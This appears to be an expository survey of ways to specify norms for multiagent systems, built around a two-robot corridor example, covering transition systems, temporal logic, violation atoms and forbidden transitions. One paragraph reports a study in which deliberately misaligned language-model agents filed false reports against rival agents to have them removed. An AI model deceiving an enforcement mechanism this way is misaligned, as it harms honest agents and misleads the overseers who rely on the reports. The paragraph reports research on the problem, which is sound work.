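# Specifying norms in multiagent systems by forbidden states, actions or behaviour

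## Norms for software agents and the models they are written over

A multiagent system consists of several programs, called agents, that act in a shared environment and choose their own actions. The agents may bid in the same market or move goods around the same warehouse, and they often have different authors. A norm is a rule that counts some of the things such a system can do as violations. Norms for software resemble laws and traffic rules, and research on them draws on sociology, legal theory and deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

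Designers use norms because they care about what the whole system does, while each agent pursues its own ends. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) describes the problem as making the system efficient while respecting the autonomy of its members. The property the designer wants the whole system to have, such as freedom from collisions, is the objective, and norms are a means to it. A badly chosen norm may leave the objective unmet even if every agent obeys, and an agent may sometimes break a good norm without causing harm.

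Designers can also write norms in ordinary language. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, ran language-model agents in three simulated environments (product marketing, competing chatbot services and a shared fishery) and put norms such as "do not post toxic content" in their prompts. Another language model then judged which agents had broken them. This seems to be the usual approach for language-model agents, whose norms rarely take the form of logic, according to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025). The drawback is that the sentences have to be interpreted, and interpretations can differ. When Ye and Steinhardt compared their judge with a more expensive one, the two agreed on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, depending on the environment.

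A formal norm closes that gap because, given a model of the system, the norm's definition determines whether a behaviour violates it. However, someone has to build the model and write the norm in its language, which domain experts may not know. *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation* (2026) raises this difficulty.

### Rules that agents can break

Boella and colleagues treat norms as soft constraints, which an agent can decide to follow or not. Programmers also constrain agents all the time without using norms. A payment function may reject negative amounts, and a robot may simply have no reverse gear. The agent cannot choose to break limits like these, so the designer has no reason to specify what happens after a breach. Boella and colleagues quote a 1993 complaint by Meyer and Wieringa that specifications often just rule out illegal behaviour, although it is very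 important to specify what should happen if the behaviour occurs anyway.

*Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena* (Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum, 2006) illustrates the difference with chess. In a computer version, a player cannot move a rook as if it were a bishop, because the program offers only legal moves. Grossi and colleagues remark that a norm "is just a fact" to an agent that cannot break it. If the game is instead played on a board, with a referee who catches and punishes every illegal move, players can still make an illegal move on purpose, perhaps to distract the opponent or to signal something. The two versions have the same rules but result in quite different games.

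The two ways of putting norms into effect are called regimentation and sanctioning. Regimentation, which the chess program uses, makes violations impossible, either by removing the forbidden action or by cancelling its effects. Sanctioning leaves violations possible but penalises them, for example with a fine. It depends on observation. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018) point out in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* that a traffic system can fine speeding drivers only if it can observe their speed.

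Writers differ on whether to call a fully regimented rule a norm. Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues (2013) report in *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that ISLANDER, an early tool for specifying electronic institutions, has norms that agents can never violate. The simplest way to accommodate such cases is to count a rule as a norm if it forbids something agents could have done before anyone regimented it. Regimentation is then one way to enforce the norm.

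Regimentation is probably the safer choice for electronic chess, but elsewhere it has drawbacks. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service in which the deliverer must wait while the addressee opens each parcel and confirms that the contents are in order. This rules out deliveries of damaged goods but makes the post slow and inconvenient for everyone. Bench-Capon, in *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems*, adds that an agent sometimes has an overriding reason to violate a norm, and regimentation prevents it from acting on that reason.

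Full regimentation may also be impossible. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, considers agents that control the heating in a building. A checking mechanism can block a command that it predicts would overheat a room, but the room may still overheat because of a disturbance that the mechanism's model leaves out. The designer has regimented only the command, so the norm about temperature still needs a monitor, a mechanism that observes the system and reports violations. Any norm about physical positions would similarly need a monitor if a robot can slide or be pushed.

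Sanctioning also depends on accurate evidence. In the simplest mechanism that Ye and Steinhardt tried, a single report from another agent permanently removed the accused from the competition. Half of the agents in each population were bad actors. In one set of runs, the researchers had made them so by training them further on insecure code or bad advice unrelated to the task. In the marketing and chatbot environments, the bad agents filed false reports against their competitors, and the mechanism removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, where everyone benefited from reporting agents that overfished, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate and the mechanism worked better.

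### The corridor as a transition system

To state a norm exactly, a designer needs a description of everything the system can do, including what the norm forbids. The usual description is a transition system, a graph whose nodes are states and whose edges are transitions. A state is the configuration of the whole system at one moment, and a transition is a step from one state to the next, caused by the agents' actions. One state is the start state, and every state is labelled with the basic facts that are true in it.

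A transition system is a tuple (S, R, s₀, V), where S is the set of states, R ⊆ S × S is the set of transitions, s₀ is the start state, and V assigns to each state its set of facts. Alechina, Dastani and Logan take S to be finite and require every state to have at least one outgoing transition, so the system can always continue.

Two robots, A and B, approach a one-lane corridor from opposite ends. Each robot is before the corridor, in it or past it. At each step, a robot either stays where it is or advances one place, and once past the corridor it stays there. This example is adapted from *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013), where two cars meet at a bottleneck in the road.

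With three positions for each robot there are 3 × 3 = 9 states. The pair (before, in) stands for the state in which A is before the corridor and B is in it, and the start state is (before, before). A single robot has five possible moves: it can stay before the corridor, enter, stay in, leave, or stay past. Any move of A can go together with any move of B, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 transitions. They leave the nine states in these numbers:

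| | B before | B in | B past |
|---|---|---|---|
| A before | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| A in | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| A past | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Each count includes the step in which neither robot moves and the system stays in the same state.

The system moves from state to state through joint actions, each of which combines the actions that all agents take in the same step. If A advances from (before, before), the next state is (in, before) if B stays and (in, in) if B advances too. An agent choosing its action therefore does not know which joint action it is about to take part in. Bench-Capon, whose own example has two trains and a narrow tunnel, believes this is the main reason norms so often forbid actions when the aim is to prevent a state.

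The dangerous state is (in, in), which the robots can still leave, like the cars in the example of Bulling and colleagues. Bench-Capon models the matching state as a crash with no way out. Both choices are defensible, but they affect what the norms can regulate. Two robots that have met in the corridor might still have a duty to clear it, while after a crash there is no later conduct to regulate.

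The graph also shows the difference between fixed limits and norms. No transition leads from "in" back to "before", so the robots cannot reverse, and a norm against reversing would have nothing to forbid. Four transitions lead into (in, in), counting the one in which both robots stay there, so a norm can class that state as a violation. To regiment the norm, a designer would delete the state and the seven transitions into or out of it, leaving 8 states and 18 transitions.

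A run is a complete, infinite sequence of states that the system can go through from its start. A history is the finite part of a run that has happened so far. On one run, B enters first and A enters just as B leaves:

(before, before), (before, in), (in, past), (past, past), (past, past), …

After two steps the history consists of the first three states. No run in the corridor changes state more than four times, since each robot can advance only twice. There are still infinitely many runs, because a robot can wait any number of steps before it moves.

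Histories matter because the current state may not show how the system got there. The system can reach (in, past) harmlessly, directly from (before, in), or it can pass through (in, in) first. Some definitions, including the one in *Controller synthesis method for multi-agent system based on temporal logic specification* (2025), record the actions in a run as well as the states. This would add nothing for the corridor, since two successive states already show what each robot did, but it matters in systems where different actions can lead to the same next state.

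### Describing runs in linear temporal logic

Designers cannot list infinitely many runs, so they describe them in a formal language, most commonly linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas combine basic facts, such as inA for "A is in the corridor" or pastB for "B is past it", using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "if … then" (→) and operators for time. A formula is true or false at a given position on a given run.

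- X φ ("next") is true if φ is true one step later. X inA means that A will be in the corridor at the next step.
- G φ ("always") is true if φ is true now and at every later position. G ¬(inA ∧ inB) means that the robots never share the corridor from now on.
- F φ ("eventually") is true if φ is true now or at some later position. F pastB means that B gets past sooner or later.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true if ψ is true now or at some later position, and φ is true at every position from now up to that one. beforeA U pastB means that A stays before the corridor until B is past.

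"Until" is stronger than the English word suggests, because it requires that B eventually gets past. The formula beforeA U pastB requires beforeA to hold only in the states before pastB becomes true, so the run above satisfies it even though A enters in the same step in which B leaves. Two of the four operators are abbreviations. F φ is short for "true U φ", and G φ is short for ¬F¬φ.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first position, and a transition system satisfies a formula if all its runs do. The corridor satisfies G(pastA → X pastA), since A never comes back. It does not satisfy the rule G ¬(inA ∧ inB), since the robots can break it by both entering at once.

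### Forbidden states, actions and behaviour

Alechina, Dastani and Logan classify norms by what they forbid. A state-based norm forbids a set of states, an action-based norm forbids a set of actions or transitions, and a behaviour-based norm forbids a set of runs. They sometimes call the last two "transition-based" and "path-based". In each case, the forbidden set is the norm's violation set.

A state-based norm for the corridor might forbid both robots from being in it at the same time. Its violation set contains one of the nine states, (in, in). An action-based norm might give B priority: when both robots are before the corridor, A must not enter. This forbids two of the 25 transitions, those from (before, before) to (in, before) and to (in, in). A behaviour-based norm might require B to get past the corridor eventually. It forbids every run on which B stays before or in the corridor forever,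 whatever A does.

The last of these norms covers a case that the priority rule misses. If B never moves, A keeps waiting as the priority rule requires, so the robots never meet, but neither gets through. Only the behaviour-based norm classifies this run as a violation. No single state or step is enough to identify the violation, since at every moment B could still set off later.

The classification concerns how a designer gives a norm, and one norm may mix the styles. Bulling and colleagues have a norm for their road that carries over to the corridor as

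G((beforeA ∧ beforeB) → ¬X inA) ∧ G ¬(inA ∧ inB).

The left half of the norm is the priority rule, which is about transitions, and the right half is about states. Bulling and colleagues nevertheless define the whole norm as a set of runs.

Alechina, Dastani and Logan also distinguish norms given directly as a set from norms given as a formula. A designer can forbid the set {(in, in)}, or forbid all states in which inA ∧ inB is true. In the nine-state corridor these are equivalent. If the designer adds a third robot, the states become triples and the designer has to draw up the set again, while the formula still works. Norms on runs need some kind of finite description, and G ¬pastB picks out all the infinitely many runs on which B never gets past. Alechina, Dastani and Logan concede that the distinction is often blurred, because designers usually write the model itself in a formal language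 too. Sets can express more norms than formulas can. Bulling and colleagues note that some norms on runs have no LTL formula. An example would be a rule that B may enter only after an even number of steps.

Whatever falls outside a norm's violation set complies with the norm. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, base their account of law on the same idea, citing the legal maxim "everything which is not forbidden is allowed". In their example, three factories share a river that can absorb the waste of two factories a day. A law is a set of banned discharges, and a factory complies as long as it makes none of them. This definition is convenient, but it also counts an agent as compliant when the norm never applied to it.

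Sources differ on which of the two sets they call the norm. Alechina, Dastani and Logan start from the violating runs, while Bulling and colleagues define a norm as the set of desired runs, which every other run violates. Each set determines the other, so the choice makes no substantive difference, but the formula used under one convention is the negation of the formula used under the other. F pastB describes the runs that comply, and its negation, G ¬pastB, describes the runs that do not.

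## Writing a norm as a set of forbidden states

To write a state-based norm, a designer lists the facts that matter, decides which combinations of them are violations, and marks every state in which such a combination holds. For the norm that the robots must never both be in the corridor, only inA and inB matter. These two facts can combine in four ways, which cover the nine states as follows:

| A in the corridor? | B in the corridor? | Number of states | Violation? |
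|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 4 | no |
| yes | no | 2 | no |
| no | yes | 2 | no |
| yes | yes | 1 | yes |

The norm forbids one state, (in, in), and the designer can write it without looking at any of the 25 transitions.

Choosing the facts is often the hardest part, since a norm can use only facts that the model records. Suppose one robot sometimes breaks down in the corridor and the other has to go in and tow it out. The designer may want to allow both robots in the corridor during a tow, but the nine states do not show whether one is under way. Adding the fact "towing" splits each state into two. The norm then forbids only the one state out of 18 in which both robots are in the corridor and neither is towing the other.

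Listing forbidden states one by one soon becomes impractical. With ten robots there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, and at least two robots are in the corridor in 52,905 of them. A single rule covers all of these by making any state with two different robots in the corridor a violation. Such rules rest on an older idea from deontic logic.

### Anderson's reduction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* trace the idea to a typescript by Stig Kanger that circulated in 1950 and to work by Alan Ross Anderson from 1956 on. Anderson defined obligation in terms of a special proposition V, which stands for "the violation" or "the bad thing", as Lokhorst (2008) reports in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*. Many later authors write Viol instead. To call p obligatory is to claim that if p is false, there is a violation:

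O p = ¬p → Viol

The arrow has to be stronger than the "if … then" of ordinary propositional logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. Otherwise everything that is true would be obligatory. In the start state, for example, A is before the corridor, so "if A is not before the corridor, there is a violation" would be true, and A would be obliged to stay there. Anderson's 1967 system avoids this with relevant implication, which requires the two parts to be relevant to each other. Alechina, Dastani and Logan say more simply that ¬p must necessarily imply a violation. In a transition system, "necessarily" is most naturally read as "in every state", so p is obligatory if Viol is true in every state where p is false.

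Viol is now a violation atom, a fact that, like inA, is true in some states and false in others. It matters that the atom concerns only the current state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* considers a definition that instead looks only at worlds where nobody ever breaks a norm. A parent may have a duty to lock the front door at night only because people have broken the norms against theft and murder, so the duty would not exist in those worlds.

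The reduction leads to Ross's paradox. If you ought to mail a letter, then you also ought to mail it or burn it, since anyone who does neither has failed to mail it. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, say that logicians typically attribute the paradox to the everyday meaning of "or". It seems harmless for a designer, because the second obligation forbids only states that the first already forbids.

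A more practical problem is that a single violation atom only divides states into good and bad. Pigozzi and van der Torre discuss an example by Prakken and Sergot with three norms. There ought to be no dog. If there is a dog, there ought to be a sign, and if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign. With a single atom, having a dog and a sign is just as much a violation as having a dog and no sign, so the norm about what to do if there is a dog has no effect. The designer can solve this by giving each norm its own atom:

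| | Sign | No sign |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | viol₁ | viol₁, viol₂ |
| No dog | viol₃ | none |

A dog owner who puts up a sign now breaks one norm instead of two.

### Counts-as rules

Designers often write the rules that produce violation atoms in the form "X counts as Y in context C". Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, credit this form to the philosopher John Searle. The corridor norm becomes "both robots being in the corridor counts as a violation in the context where neither is towing the other", or

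inA ∧ inB ⇒ Viol in context ¬towing.

Some counts-as rules, such as "cars count as vehicles", do not forbid anything. Another example, from *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, is that raising a hand during an auction counts as making a bid. Such rules use brute facts, such as a raised hand, to create institutional facts, which exist only because an institution recognises them. Philosophers call these rules constitutive, as opposed to regulative rules, which forbid or require something.

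Constitutive rules help a norm designer because violation rules can refer to the institutional facts they create. Suppose people also push trolleys through the corridor. The designer can write that robots and trolleys count as vehicles, and that two vehicles in the corridor count as a violation. If the warehouse later buys a cleaning machine, the designer only has to classify it as a vehicle.

Researchers disagree about how deep the difference between regulative and constitutive norms goes. Alechina, Dastani and Logan note that the violation atom can be seen as an institutional fact. Grossi goes further and treats regulative norms as a special case of constitutive ones, reading "p is obligatory" as "not-p counts as V". Roversi rejects the opposite reduction, of constitutive rules to regulative ones, but suggests that the distinction lies in how people use a rule and is a matter of degree.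 The term "counts as" is also ambiguous. *On the Logic of Constitutive Rules*, by Grossi, Meyer and Dignum, separates three meanings, the weakest of which is classification within a context. A designer can probably leave these questions open, because in practice a counts-as rule forbids something if it leads to a violation atom, directly or through other rules.

### From a late book to a fine

Alechina, Dastani and Logan illustrate the use of these rules with a library, an example from work by Dastani, Grossi and Meyer. The library has a norm against returning books late:

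- {book(a), late(a)} ⇒ {viol₁}
- {viol₁} ⇒ {fined}

The first rule is a counts-as rule, which leads from brute facts about book a to a violation. The second is a sanction rule, which leads from the violation back to a brute fact, the fine. Because the rules are separate, the library can change the penalty without changing the norm.

*Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, describes a programming language that applies such rules. Whenever an agent acts, the program computes the new brute facts. It then applies the counts-as rules until nothing new follows, so one institutional fact can lead to another. Finally, it applies the sanction rules and adds any sanctions to the brute facts.

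The program recomputes the violations after every action, but brute facts remain until an action changes them. If the library works this way, viol₁ disappears when the borrower returns the book, while the fine stays on record. A borrower who keeps the book for another month gets no second fine, because "fined" is either true or false. A library that charges by the day would need more detailed facts. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) address a related problem by replacing violation atoms with logical operators that can track repeated violations.

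The same framework has a separate atom, viol⊥, for violations that the system should make impossible. The library could use it for a rare book that must not leave the building. Dastani and colleagues work through a similar case, a train station with these rules:

- {at platform, no ticket} ⇒ {viol₁}
- {in train, no ticket} ⇒ {viol⊥}
- {viol₁} ⇒ {fined 10 euros}

A passenger who enters the platform without a ticket gets a fine. If the passenger then tries to board, the program blocks the action because viol⊥ would be true in the next state. The passenger can buy a ticket on the platform, which ends the violation but does not cancel the fine, and then board. So the program blocks boarding only when it would lead to a forbidden state, even though boarding does not appear in the norm. To charge ticketless travellers a higher fine instead of stopping them, the designer need only replace viol⊥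 with an ordinary violation atom and add a sanction rule for it.

### Obligations and conflicts

A set of forbidden states can also express an obligation. Deontic logic usually defines a prohibition of p as an obligation that p be false, so an obligation that p be true is equivalent to a prohibition of not-p. If a car must have insurance, the designer forbids every state in which it has none.

When a norm says what must hold, the forbidden states are those in which it does not hold, and it is easy to pick the wrong ones. If the corridor must be empty, the forbidden states are the five in which at least one robot is in it, not just (in, in). Obligations that agents need time to fulfil are also easy to get wrong. As a state-based norm, "B must be past the corridor" forbids the six states in which B is not past. These include the start state, so B is in violation before it can move. If the designer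 meant that B must get past eventually, the norm has to be about runs.

Two state-based norms can also conflict. Alechina, Dastani and Logan mention a car that must not park at a certain place but has to load cargo there. If it can load only while parked, it violates the prohibition if it parks and the obligation if it doesn't. The driver can choose which penalty to accept if violations are sanctioned, but full regimentation rules out every state the car could be in.

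The first systems of deontic logic ruled out such conflicts with an axiom that p and its opposite are never both obligatory. In terms of violation atoms, this amounts to assuming that at least one state is free of violations, since two opposite obligations would together mark every state as a violation. Broersen, Gabbay and colleagues consider these systems unsuitable for analysing normative reasoning because these systems do not allow conflicts. A designer who notices a conflict can often remove it by adding a context, for instance by making parking a violation only when the car is not loading. If the conflict remains, the agents need a way to decide which norm to follow.

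*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) introduced an agent architecture that puts rules in order. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each of these is a set of rules of the form "if a, then b", and in the simplest version every rule has its own number. A rule is applicable if the agent has already concluded a and has not concluded the opposite of b. The agent repeatedly applies the applicable rule with the lowest number.

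Alechina, Dastani and Logan give the example of an agent that intends to go to a conference. It is obliged to take a cheap room and also obliged to take a room close to the venue, but it believes that no room is both. Suppose the beliefs have the lowest numbers, followed by the intention, the cheap-room obligation and the close-room obligation. The agent first concludes that it will go, then that the room will be cheap, and then, from its beliefs, that the room will not be close. The close-room rule no longer applies, so the agent takes a cheap room further away. If the two obligations swapped numbers, it would take an expensive room near the venue.

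An agent that uses fixed numbers can be short-sighted, because it settles each conflict before it has seen all the consequences. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues borrow an example in which Al owes incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and has to tell Bob if he does not intend to do Bob's. Bob's task may be trivial, but dropping it without telling Bob could make Al seem unreliable, and Al should consider that before choosing. The full version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions and then selects one. Either way, BOID determines only what the agent tries to do. An obligation it passes over remains in force, and the system can still record a violation.

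### Actions, agents and history

An advantage of state-based norms is that the designer does not have to know every action that could lead to a forbidden state. Suppose an engineer gives both robots a reverse gear. Each robot can now enter the corridor from either end, and the number of transitions into (in, in) rises from four to nine. The unchanged norm covers the five new transitions, whereas a designer who had listed forbidden transitions would have to add them. 2OPL, a programming language for organisations of agents, is built on norms of this kind. Its programmers describe the states that agents should bring about or avoid, and leave the choice of actions to the agents.

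A forbidden state does not identify who is at fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a claim about what someone ought to do requires an agent, while a claim about what ought to be does not. Dastani and colleagues describe their norms as "ought-to-be" norms and leave "ought-to-do" norms for future work. If A drives into the corridor while B is already there, A seems to be at fault. If both enter at once, they presumably share the blame. The state and its violation atom are the same in both cases, so a sanction rule that starts from this atom cannot determine which robot to fine.

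Regimentation has the same problem. If both robots try to enter at once, the system must stop at least one of them, and the norm doesn't specify which. Including agents' names in the facts helps when a state is clearly attributable to one agent, as when the library records who borrowed a book, but it doesn't help much when several agents produce the state together.

A forbidden state also doesn't record how the agent reached it. A robot that drives into an occupied corridor ends up in the same state as one that another machine pushes in. If the designer wants to excuse the second robot, the model needs a fact that distinguishes the two cases.

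Norms that depend on history raise a similar problem, since the robots can reach (in, past) whether or not they met in the corridor. A state can include facts that record some history, such as late(a), which shows that the due date has passed. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe a logic by Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer in which a violation lasts until an agent performs a repair action. In one example, being in a train station is a violation until the agent buys a subscription. To track this, the logic duplicates the system's states, so that the violation is active in one copy and repaired in the other. With extra facts of this kind, forbidden states can express many more norms, though not the norm that B must eventually get past.

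## Writing a norm as a set of forbidden actions or transitions

A norm that forbids the state (in, in) does not determine which robot should have waited. An action-based norm can, because it specifies what an agent must not do and in which situation. Many institutions use both styles. *A Unified Logical Framework for Reasoning about Deontic Properties of Actions and States* (Kulicki, Trypuz and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from universities, where a rule that teachers must not disclose a student's file to third parties forbids an action, and a rule against food in laboratories forbids a state.

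### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) give an early formal version of this style in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. They had in mind a building at Stanford with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. No single programmer could plan for all the robots, and robots that had to negotiate every encounter might do little else. They proposed giving the robots social laws instead, such as a rule that every robot keeps to the right of the path.

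Formally, a social law is a set of constraints. Each constraint is a pair (a, φ) that forbids the action a in every state where the condition φ is true. A law has at most one constraint per action, so φ has to cover every state in which the law forbids a.

A social law removes some of an agent's options, but it also makes the effects of the remaining ones easier to predict. A driver who knows nothing about the other cars must allow for a collision when turning left, but can count on completing the turn if everyone follows the traffic rules. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's model, the set of states that may follow an action therefore depends on the law in force, and a stricter law never makes that set larger.

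A law can also be too strict. Forbidding all motion would prevent collisions, but no robot could reach its destination. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore designate certain states as focal states and look for a law under which every agent can plan a way from any focal state to any other, whatever legal actions the other agents take.

Their main example is robots moving on a grid of n × n points. One law makes all the robots follow a single winding loop through every point. This prevents collisions even if the robots cannot sense one another, but a robot may have to travel around the whole grid to reach a point next to it. Another law, for robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, uses one-way lanes and priority at junctions. Under this law, a trip that would take a lone robot n units of time takes about 3n, as long as there are few robots for the size of the grid.

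For simplicity, Shoham and Tennenholtz assume that the same law applies to every agent. In the corridor, this can cause deadlock. If neither robot may enter while the other is waiting at the far end, the law forbids three of the four transitions from the start state and leaves only the one in which both robots stay, so they wait forever. The grid law avoids deadlock at its junctions by letting the robot that arrives first go first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority. The corridor needs a similar rule, such as the rule that gives B priority.

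*Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) keeps the pairs of actions and conditions but lets each agent have its own. Each condition specifies when an action is allowed, and can refer to what agents can achieve. For example, a designer could let A enter only in states where B can still ensure that it gets past.

### Norms as sets of transitions

In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge define norms directly on the graph, without naming actions. They start from a transition system with a set of transitions R and label each transition with the agent that causes it. A norm is a set η ⊆ R of forbidden transitions such that R \ η is total, meaning every state keeps at least one permitted transition out of it. To see what happens if everyone obeys, the designer deletes η from the graph.

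A designer can easily break this restriction by accident. To keep traffic flowing, for example, a designer might forbid all nine transitions in which neither robot moves. But in (past, past) the robots can only stay where they are, so they cannot comply. Exempting that state solves the problem and leaves eight forbidden transitions.

Without the exemption, we also can't reason sensibly about the norm. Runs are infinite, but after the deletion at least one robot has to advance at every step until both are stuck in (past, past). The reduced corridor therefore has no runs, so any claim about all of its runs is true, including that the robots never meet and that they always do.

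Ågotnes and colleagues call the restriction a reasonableness constraint, but many unreasonable norms satisfy it. A norm that forbids all 16 transitions in which a robot moves satisfies it because every state still has a permitted transition back to itself. Shoham and Tennenholtz would reject this norm if their focal states included one on each side of the corridor.

The restriction also applies to the system as a whole, so the only permitted transition out of a state may be one that a particular agent cannot take. Galimullin and Kuijer instead assume that every agent has at least one allowed action in every state. If a law forbids everything an agent could do in some state, they treat the law as not applying to that agent there, and the agent may do anything. A designer who forbids one action too many in a state could therefore leave an agent unrestricted there.

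The labels let us delete only the forbidden transitions of certain agents, and so study what happens when the others disobey. Ågotnes and colleagues need only one label per transition because agents in their model never act at the same time. The corridor robots do act at the same time, so each transition needs a label for each robot's action. Kulicki and colleagues describe a model of this kind, and add that a transition can be unacceptable for one agent but not for another.

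Consider the norm that the robots must not enter the corridor in the same step. It forbids one transition out of 25, the one from (before, before) to (in, in), and the start state keeps three permitted exits. The robots can still meet in the corridor, because four transitions lead into (in, in):

| From | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| (before, before) | enters | enters |
| (in, before) | stays | enters |
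| (before, in) | enters | stays |
| (in, in) | stays | stays |

To stop the robots from meeting, the designer must also forbid each robot to enter while the other is in the corridor. A sanction rule can then fine just the robot that entered, whereas the ban on entering together is a norm for a group, like Alechina, Dastani and Logan's example in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that no more than three schoolchildren may enter a shop together. If the robots took turns to move, they could never enter in the same step, so the ban on entering together would forbid nothing.

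### Forbidding an action or forbidding a transition

Now suppose A can enter the corridor by rolling in slowly or by sprinting, and both actions lead to the same next state. If a transition is just a pair of states, the two actions give the same transition, so the designer cannot forbid sprinting without forbidding A to enter at all. Kulicki and colleagues avoid this by labelling each transition with an action as well as a start and an end state, so several transitions can connect the same two states. A then has six moves instead of five, which makes 30 transitions. A norm against sprinting forbids five of them, one for each move B can make at the same time.

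Their example is a building contract with a deadline and safety rules. Safe and unsafe work can both end with the job done and nobody hurt. The safety rules forbid the unsafe work even then, so the norm has to refer to the action itself.

A ban on an action is also easier to comply with than a ban on a transition. If A is forbidden to enter from the start state, it can comply whatever B does. But if the norm forbids the transition in which both robots enter, A can't be sure of complying when it enters, because B may enter too.

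Designers can also forbid actions according to the change they cause. Hjelmblom (2014), in *Normative Positions within Norm-Regulated Transition System Situations*, sorts transitions into four types by whether a given fact is true before the step and whether it is true after. A norm prohibits some of these types, and an agent must not perform any action that would cause a prohibited transition. In his example, agents can paint the main building of an estate white or black. If a norm prohibits the two types in which the colour changes, an agent may not paint a white building black but may repaint it white, whereas a norm against painting would forbid both.

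### Obligations to act

An obligation to perform an action is a ban on every alternative. Bench-Capon points out in *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms* that if an agent has five actions, obliging it to perform one means removing the other four. Each of the four may belong to several joint actions, so the number of transitions to remove can grow quickly. Prohibitions are therefore typically simpler to write.

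Ågotnes and colleagues give an example of such an obligation, in which four people at a conference share one printer, two scanners and three computers. Anyone who holds all the equipment they need must release it when their turn comes. Written as a set of forbidden transitions, the norm consists of every step after which that person still holds something.

A designer might require any robot in the corridor to leave at the next step. A robot there can only stay or leave, so the norm forbids staying. A stays in the corridor in five transitions and B in five, with one in common, so the norm forbids nine transitions. Every state still has at least one permitted transition. From (in, in), the only one is the transition in which both robots leave. An obligation written this way is always due immediately, because waiting is one of the alternatives it forbids.

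Opposite obligations conflict in much the same way as when norms are written as forbidden states. In the logic of Kulicki and colleagues, two opposite obligations both hold in a state exactly when every transition from that state is forbidden. The requirement that every state have at least one permitted transition therefore rules out such conflicts.

### Marking both states and transitions

A designer may want to forbid some states and some transitions in the same system. Sergot (2004), in *(C+)++*, presents a language for doing so, which he and Robert Craven developed further in later work. Permitted states and transitions are "green" and forbidden ones are "red". The two sets of colours have to fit together according to what Sergot calls the green-green-green constraint:

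if (s, ε, s′) ∈ R_green and s ∈ S_green, then s′ ∈ S_green.

Here S_green and R_green are the sets of green states and transitions, and ε is the label of the transition from s to s′. The constraint requires a permitted transition from a permitted state to end in a permitted state, and it allows every other combination.

If a designer forbids the state (in, in) but permits all 25 transitions, three of the transitions break the constraint. They lead into (in, in) from the permitted states (before, before), (in, before) and (before, in), so the norm permits the robots to move into a state it forbids. To repair the norm, the designer must forbid these three transitions too. The constraint does not affect the transition in which both robots stay in (in, in), because it starts in a forbidden state. Requiring the robots to clear the corridor would take a separate norm.

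Sergot's language makes such repairs automatically. For example, suppose the balance of a bank account is a multiple of 10 euros, and a negative balance is forbidden. The customer can deposit 10 euros or withdraw 10 or 20, but must not withdraw anything when the balance is zero or negative. No rule mentions withdrawing 20 euros from a balance of 10, which leads to −10. The language first marks all states that no rule forbids as green. It then marks every step from a green state to a red one as red, including this withdrawal, and finally marks the remaining steps as green. The order matters because marking all unmentioned steps as green first would permit this withdrawal.

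Marking the steps first would give an absurd result. The withdrawal from 10 to −10 would be green, so a balance of 10 would have to be red. A balance of 20 would then have to be red too, because a permitted withdrawal leads from 20 to 10, and the same reasoning would make every higher balance red.

The bank example also shows why the constraint applies only to steps from permitted states. If a customer who is 20 euros overdrawn deposits 10, the balance is still negative, but the deposit seems acceptable. Conversely, a bank could forbid small withdrawals as a nuisance, even when they leave a healthy balance.

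The automatic bans can apply to unexpected agents. In another of Sergot's examples, two men and a woman share a house with two rooms, and one of them changes rooms at each step. A norm forbids a man and a woman to be alone together in a room. If all three are in the same room and one man walks out, he takes the forbidden step, although he is not one of the two left alone together. In every permitted state, only the woman may move. A designer who writes only the norm about states might not have intended this.

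The constraint can also leave a state with no permitted transition out of it. If the robots could not wait, the only transition from the start state would lead to (in, in). The constraint would forbid that transition, so the robots would be in violation whatever they did. Kulicki and colleagues, who include Sergot and Craven, make the constraint optional by expressing it as a formula that a designer can add to the other norms, though they consider it generally desirable.

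These models draw on two older logics. John-Jules Meyer's 1988 dynamic deontic logic extends Anderson's idea of a violation atom to actions, and forbids an action if it leads to a state of violation. In the corridor, this forbids all four steps into (in, in), including the one in which both robots stay there. Sergot objects that if one bank customer has a negative balance, Meyer's definition forbids another customer from depositing money in their own account, because the violation remains afterwards. Van der Meyden's 1996 dynamic logic of permission responded to problems in Meyer's logic and classifies transitions, not states. It can therefore forbid a step even if its result is harmless, as when A enters an empty corridor out of turn.

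### Where the style works and where it falls short

Action-based norms suit designers who care how a result is achieved or need to know whom to hold responsible. However, agents must be able to recognise the situations in which the norm applies. Shoham and Tennenholtz remark that a law against leaving garbage in public places assumes that agents can identify both garbage and public places. In Bench-Capon's train example, the eastbound train may enter a tunnel only when the westbound train is away from it. On a long track, the eastbound train may be unable to see where the other train is, so he suggests adding a signal and forbidding trains to move while the signal is down.

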